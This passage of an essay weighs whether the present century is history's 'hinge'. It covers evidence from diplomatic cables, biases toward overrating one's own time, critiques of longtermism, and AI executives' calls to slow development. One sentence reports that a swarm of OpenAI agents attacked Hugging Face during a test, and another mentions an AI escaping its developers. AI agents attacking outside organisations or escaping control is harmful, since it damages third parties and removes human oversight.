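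To measure how important each cable had seemed at the time, the researchers used the labels that diplomats had attached. "Cherokee", for example, marked a cable for the president or secretary of state. Two historians who had read hundreds of the cables gave 22 such labels positive or negative weights, and each cable's score was the sum of its labels' weights. To measure how important the cables seemed to historians later, the researchers used *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary history, which State Department historians compile decades after the events. Its compilers had chosen only 1,723 of the cables, or about 1 in 1,100.

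The score identified the chosen cables well when the researchers mixed them with an equal number of others, but its accuracy fell sharply as they added more of the routine cables that make up nearly all of the collection. Still, eight of the ten highest-scoring cables in the whole collection concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution.

They also trained a computer model to imitate Danto's chronicler. They gave it the text and labels of the cables from 1973 to 1978, along with the historians' choices among them, then tested whether it could pick out the historic cables of 1979. The historians had chosen 168 of the roughly 321,700 cables from that year.

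| Cables from 1979 | Diplomats' labels | Computer model |
|---|---|---|
| Picked out as important | 770 | 200 |
| Of these, chosen by historians | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Historic cables missed | 151 | 141 |

About 10 per cent of the historic cables had a high score based on the diplomats' labels, compared with 0.23 per cent of the rest. A high score was therefore strong evidence, multiplying the odds that a cable was historic by about 43 (the Bayes factor). But historic cables are so rare that only about 1 in 45 of the high-scoring cables turned out to be historic.

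The model did better, but it still missed most of the historic cables. It ranked one of them almost last. That cable was part of a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and looked like routine administration, and no other cable in the published volumes for those years resembled it. Historians now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

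The true accuracy may be somewhat higher than these numbers, because diplomats sent many cables about each negotiation and the historians probably printed only a few of them. The researchers read the model's 173 false alarms and found that 83 concerned the same subjects as its correct choices. If all of those count as correct, more than half of its 200 choices were right. The diplomats' labels are also an imperfect record of what they thought. A diplomat who marks a cable secret and urgent wants it read quickly and kept quiet, but may not expect anyone to remember it in thirty years.

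We can learn even less from the study about whole centuries, because it covers one government's business over seven years, and a few decades of hindsight are very short compared with the future MacAskill has in mind. It also measures importance to historians, not how much anyone could have done. Its most useful lesson for the hinge debate is that people can have a real ability to spot important events and still be wrong nearly every time they think they have spotted one.

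### Reasons to overrate the present

In 1974 Jib Fowles, an American academic, gave the name "chronocentrism" to the belief that one's own times matter more than any others. Naming a bias doesn't show how common it is, or that a particular person has it, since somebody living at the most important time would be right to think so.

Psychologists have measured a related mistake in people's views of their own lives. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published a study of more than 19,000 people. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger expected. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion. Critics objected that the study mostly compared different people, and that participants may have exaggerated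 how much they had changed, in which case their memories were wrong rather than their predictions.

Even if the illusion is real, it may not extend from personal tastes to world history. If it does, it could lead people to either overestimate or underestimate the importance of their own time. Someone who expected little to change after 2100 might wrongly conclude that this century's choices will be final, while someone who expected little to change before 2100 would miss a pivotal period that was about to begin.

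Surveys are better evidence that people often think they live at a decisive time. In 2022 the Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 American adults whether "we are living in the end times", and 39 per cent said yes, including 63 per cent of evangelical Protestants. If everybody would say yes when it was true, and 39 per cent would say yes when it was false, one person's yes would have a Bayes factor of about 2.6, which is very weak evidence. Most of those who said yes presumably had religious reasons, though, so the survey shows how little we can learn from a general feeling that the end is near. It has little bearing on an argument such as Ord's, which people can check step by step.

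People may also overrate whatever technology is new. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the British historian David Edgerton complained that histories of technology are mostly about inventions, when they should be about the things people use. The German army invaded the Soviet Union with more than 600,000 horses, though we associate the Second World War with tanks, rockets and the atom bomb. Edgerton also noticed that people kept making the same promises about new machines. They said that the aeroplane would bring peace by drawing nations together, and they said the same of the radio. He advises asking how much a technology is used and what people would have used instead. This is a good correction to excitement about the latest invention, but it works less well for technologies that matter because of a small chance of catastrophe, such as nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since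 1945.

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* lists things whose dangers people once exaggerated, including trains, bicycles, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and horse manure in the streets. One could make an equally long list of things people wrongly thought safe, such as asbestos, leaded petrol and thalidomide. Unless we know how often people err in each direction, such examples don't show that we are probably exaggerating the dangers of AI. MacAskill says he doesn't like to dismiss an argument just because its supporters may be biased, and he uses the biases as a reason to be cautious about moving far from the prior.

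### How often would an ordinary century look pivotal?

The most useful number would be the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary centuries in which people would find good-looking evidence that theirs was the hinge. MacAskill uses a rate of 1 in 100, which limits the Bayes factor to 100. He assumes that people would have had such evidence in only one of the past hundred centuries. He thinks this is generous to the hinge hypothesis, and lists times when people could have found such evidence: the lifetimes of Moses, Buddha, Jesus and Muhammad, the Reformation, the colonial period, the start of the Industrial Revolution and the two world wars.

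The table shows the highest probability that the evidence could support, depending on the false-positive rate and the prior.

| Ordinary centuries that look pivotal | Largest Bayes factor | Prior of 1 in 10 | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 92% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 53% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 18% | 0.2% | 0.002% |

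If we compare this century only with the next nine, the prior is 1 in 10, and even a rate of 1 in 10 leaves the claim slightly more likely than not. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, no rate in the table makes the claim likely.

Some of MacAskill's examples probably come from unusually influential periods. The founders of the world religions, for instance, may have had more influence than almost anyone since. People in those periods who believed they lived at *one* of the most influential times may have been right, so the false-positive rate for that claim may be lower than his list suggests. But the stronger claim, that one's own century is the single most influential, could have been right in at most one century.

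The false-positive rate also depends on how convincing the evidence has to look. Prophets have announced the end of the world in many centuries, but before the twentieth nobody could have pointed to a weapon that might destroy civilisation, or to machines that could do scientific research. If we count only claims backed by evidence of that kind, the false-positive rate for the past is close to zero. But we need the rate for all ordinary centuries, including future ones, which we can't observe. If people in 2200 and 2300 also have dangerous new technologies, they will find arguments at least as good as ours, and most of those arguments will be false positives. Having no false positives in the past 10,000 years would not rule this out. Heinz von Foerster used an equation to forecast that population would become infinite in November 2026, which shows that even a mathematical argument can single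 out the wrong year.

MacAskill's factor of 100 is also an upper limit because it applies only if a real hinge would certainly look like one. The diplomats' labels picked out only a tenth of the historic cables. If people would recognise only a tenth of real hinges, evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 multiplies the odds by 10.

### Alarms that only seem false

Counting past warnings of risk as mistakes is unfair, because a lucky escape looks just like a false alarm afterwards. Suppose an expert correctly put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent in each of ten crises. There would still be about a 35 per cent chance that all ten passed safely, and historians would then record ten false alarms. Some warnings also prevent the disasters they describe. Jaspers may look mistaken because he helped to frighten governments into caution.

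The reply that disaster was avoided by luck could excuse any failed prophecy, so it needs evidence that the danger was real. There is plenty for the Cuban missile crisis. American leaders did not know in 1962 that the Soviet forces in Cuba already had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary during the crisis, learned this only in 1992. People at the time underestimated the danger, even though no war followed. There is no such evidence for the followers of the American preacher William Miller, who expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844.

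Every prediction of extinction that people can look back on has been wrong, but nobody would be left to record a correct one, so we can learn very little from this record about how seriously to take the next prediction. We can learn more from warnings about disasters that leave survivors, and some of those were right. For instance, Wells warned in 1921 that there would be another war with worse weapons.

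People have also failed to notice changes that turned out to be enormous. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engine was first used commercially, but he mentions steam engines only in passing and thought that a country could reach a point where it would stop growing richer. A generation later, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo also expected a shortage of land to limit growth. John Adams spent three years in London while the Industrial Revolution was getting under way, and he thought the great opportunity of the age was to design better legislatures. People did eventually notice the change, and by 1829 the essayist Thomas Carlyle was calling his time the "Age of Machinery".

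This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people always exaggerate the importance of their own time, but it doesn't strengthen the case for our century. If people at a real turning point often fail to see it, then our time looking like one is weaker evidence than MacAskill's figure implies. Unlike Smith, we have statistics of national output and an earlier industrial revolution to compare with our own time. These should help us notice a sudden change in growth, but they help much less in judging whether people in 2300 will have more influence than we do.

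## What does the claim do to politics and moral priorities?

If people wrongly believe that they live in the decisive century, the mistake could do more harm than misdirecting some donations. Governments have often claimed special powers by citing a unique danger, and human extinction is the greatest danger they could cite. In a 2021 column called *The Hinge of History*, the philosopher Peter Singer warned that thinking in terms of existential risk can make every other problem look tiny and make nearly anything that helps humanity survive and spread beyond Earth look justified. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once defended longtermism, makes the same charge more harshly.

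Cremer and Kemp (2021) give the most detailed version in *Democratising Risk*. Both worked at institutes that study existential risk, and Kemp later wrote *Goliath's Curse*. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines a hope that people will become something better than human with the moral views that we should create as much well-being as possible and that effects on the far future matter most.

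A simple calculation illustrates their worry. If 10^16 people are still to come, which is a low estimate among longtermists, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 10 billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive. Someone who relied only on this calculation would sacrifice a billion people to achieve that reduction.

Thorstad's argument implies that such figures also depend on the assumption that we live in a time of perils that will end soon. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1 in 6 per century, and 10 billion people lived in each century, the same cut in risk would save about 60,000 lives. That is worth a great deal, but it could not excuse an atrocity.

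Leading longtermists reject such trade-offs. Ord tells readers of *The Precipice* not to be fanatical or take drastic action on their own, and MacAskill says that calculations that seem to justify serious harm are almost always wrong in practice. Cremer and Kemp answer that Marx never meant to justify Stalin's dictatorship either. But people can abuse almost any ambitious idea, including democracy and human rights, so the critics need to show how this one in particular does harm.

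### Who is "we"?

Ord writes that if we steer humanity to safety, we will have time to think. Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. They blame a few powerful groups for most of the danger, which everyone else has to bear, and Kemp makes the same argument in his later book. A story about humanity growing up makes this imbalance hard to see.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is a good example. It caused a stir when it appeared in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026). Amodei writes that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and that its survival will depend on its character as a species. But a few companies, including his own, are building this power, and most people have had no say in whether they should.

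Longtermists can rightly reply that "humanity" refers to the victims, not the culprits. An engineered pandemic would kill farmers in Malawi as well as the people who made it, and the farmers would probably get a vaccine last. But whom we blame affects the remedy we choose. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord considers AI the greatest risk, yet recommends research on making it safe rather than delaying it or putting it under democratic control.

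They also doubt that the usual definitions of existential risk reflect what most people want. By Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years but never made much more technological progress. Few people outside a small circle would call that a catastrophe. In the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 survey of its members, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men, and their median age was in the early thirties.

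Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the ideas that motivate much of the work on human-level AI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They think the old prejudices survive in the AI industry, and that the industry builds systems that harm marginalised groups and escapes blame by talking about safety and the good of humanity.

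Transhumanism has a real historical link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society a few years later. But an idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true, and this history has no bearing on the accuracy of Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. The bundle also groups together people who want opposite things, since some effective altruists have campaigned to stop the companies that others work for. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly, and to give up on a machine that does everything. This advice doesn't depend on the history, and many people who fear extinction would agree with it.

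Amodei has since become clearer about who is responsible. In November 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He rejected the idea that building it is like rolling "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

### Decisions in a hurry

Cremer and Kemp call governments' habit of responding to threats by strengthening their own authority the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and twenty years later the act still supported a large surveillance network. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because people already regarded them as a threat to civilisation. American leaders let the president alone order their use, and created a system of secrecy that Cremer and Kemp doubt did much to stop the weapons from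 spreading.

They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers allowed for how severe the disasters were. This is weaker evidence than the nuclear case, because a government may use more emergency powers when its response is already going badly.

Cremer and Kemp's most striking example from philosophy is Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world" paper. He imagines an invention that would let almost anyone destroy a city, and considers whether everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones so that officers could intervene in time. Bostrom was exploring a hypothetical case, but Cremer and Kemp object that he published it in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications, and promoted it in a TED talk. An aspiring dictator could use the paper to justify mass surveillance with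 only a slight misreading.

Longtermists have an answer here. They count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so they have at least as much reason as anyone to oppose emergency powers that might never end. Amodei himself warns that an overreaction to AI terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. This answer shows that the theory doesn't favour dictators, but it gives less protection in practice, because rulers who take emergency powers rarely think they are founding a tyranny.

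Cremer and Kemp would put proposals for reducing risk before assemblies of ordinary citizens. They rely partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of the best individuals. But everyone in that model wants the same outcome and differs only in how they look for it, whereas Cremer and Kemp stress that people want different futures. The result therefore supports consulting many kinds of people about how to prevent a pandemic, but offers little support for consulting them about which risks are worth taking. The better argument for doing that is that people should have a say in dangers that could kill them.

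Amodei's essays show how urgency can move a decision away from political institutions. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares these institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In September 2026 Amodei argued that because laws take time and AI moves fast, AI companies should meanwhile agree on standards among themselves. The Indian Express quotes the passage in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

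This is close to what the critics fear, since a handful of companies would write the rules for a technology that affects everybody. Amodei also wants legislation, and his November essay proposes principles for it. He would give outside evaluators the same access as employees so that they could check what the companies do. That would be an improvement, but the evaluators wouldn't choose the rules they check companies against. Waiting for a law doesn't return the decision to the public either, because the companies go on deciding by default while legislators deliberate.

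### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, which responds to the editorial, also quotes critics in *The Washington Post* who thought that people who worried about AI were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others. The critics were concerned about harms such as biased decisions by algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs.

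For a strict longtermist, moving resources away from smaller problems is part of the aim. Bostrom has written dismissively of "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". The usual reply to concerns about this is that the money needn't be taken from efforts to help victims of present harms. Ord points out that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on making sure its technologies don't destroy it. Some measures also address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Outside testers, for example, can check the same AI system for bias and dangerous abilities.

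Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about AI causing human extinction make people care less about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

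Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

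As intended, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the headlines changed ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
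| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment found no such fall. In that experiment, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

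Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. That wording fits the evidence better than the paper's title does. Experiments with five headlines can't show what years of news coverage would do. More importantly, participants didn't have to choose between dangers. They could rate every one a ten, while governments and parliaments have to divide limited money and debating time among them.

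We can therefore learn little from the study about money or laws. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential. Whether these grants took money from present victims depends on what its donors would otherwise have funded, which might have been research on biased algorithms, malaria nets or nothing. We would learn more by tracking grants, research jobs and parliamentary time over several years.

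Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention very well anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health than about extinction. If so, any crowding out is more likely among a few large donors and officials than among voters.

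### One premise, opposite policies

Belief in a decisive moment has led the people who run AI companies to very different conclusions, although the critics tend to assume that it pushes politics in one direction. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the takeoff had already started and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. He expected people to adapt gradually, much as they had to earlier inventions. He wanted researchers to work out how to control such systems, and then make them cheap and widely available.

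Amodei's January essay is much more anxious. It opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". At the end, Amodei imagines the same story on thousands of worlds, much as Sagan did in his passage about the time of perils. But Amodei adds that learning to make machines that think is the "hardest and final challenge", without explaining why it should be the last.

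He nonetheless rejected extreme measures. He thought they would provoke a backlash, and he pointed out that governments would be coercing people who doubt the risks and might be right. He also called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on.

Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI improves. He had changed his mind because AI was advancing much faster, partly by helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

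The reversal is smaller than it looks. In January he already wanted to deny advanced chips to autocracies so that democracies could build AI more carefully. In September he still wanted to keep China behind, and he did not ask for a halt. But his advice had changed, even though his view of the moment's importance had stayed almost the same.

Altman agreed with him and promised to admit outside evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also backed the call, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against criminals who use AI, but not against a system that escapes its developers before release.

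President Trump refused to slow down. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This is also a claim that the moment is decisive, and Trump took it as a reason to go faster. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly.

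The same premise can support either policy. Suppose that at the present pace there is a 10 per cent chance that people lose control of AI and a 10 per cent chance that a dictatorship uses it to rule the world forever, and that these would be equally bad. Suppose also that slowing down would cut the chance of losing control to 6 per cent. If it also raised the chance of dictatorship to 12 per cent, the total danger would fall from 20 to 18 per cent. If it raised that chance to 15 per cent, the total would rise to 21 per cent. Making the future a million times more valuable doesn't change which option is better, because it makes both outcomes worse by the same factor. Amodei and Trump disagree about how large the dangers are and what rivals would do, and the importance of the century doesn't answer either question.

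Both men also have interests at stake. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a public share sale, and Quartz described Amodei's January warning as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital". A company that calls its product powerful enough to threaten humanity is also advertising it. But a real slowdown would cost Anthropic money, so self-interest doesn't clearly explain the September essay. Self-interest is a better reason to want outsiders to check the company's claims than to assume they are false.

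### Reducing risk without the hinge

Governments could have good reason to prevent catastrophes even if this century were quite ordinary. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley make this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They object that the usual longtermist argument implies that people alive today should make extreme sacrifices for future generations, which they think voters would not accept and a democratic government shouldn't impose. Shulman and Thornley would instead use the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to road safety and pollution.

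Suppose a ten-year programme costing $400 billion lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. The United States has about 340 million people, so the programme would save 340,000 American lives on average, at about $1.2 million each. American transport officials consider it worth spending roughly $13 million to prevent one death. By that standard, the programme would be well worth its cost even if we counted only Americans alive today.

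The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk, which nobody can measure. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, or about 0.13 per cent per decade, so by their estimate the programme would have to remove about three-quarters of the risk in a decade. If it lowered the risk by only 0.01 points, each life saved would cost about $12 million and the programme would barely be worthwhile. But the calculation leaves out smaller disasters, and a programme that also prevented a pandemic like Covid would save many more lives.

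Cost-benefit analysis gives little weight to some things longtermists want, such as shelters in which a few thousand people could survive and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley think many citizens would pay a modest amount for these out of concern for future generations, and that governments should include this willingness to pay in their analysis. They expect such a policy to reduce existential risk almost as much as a strict longtermist one would.
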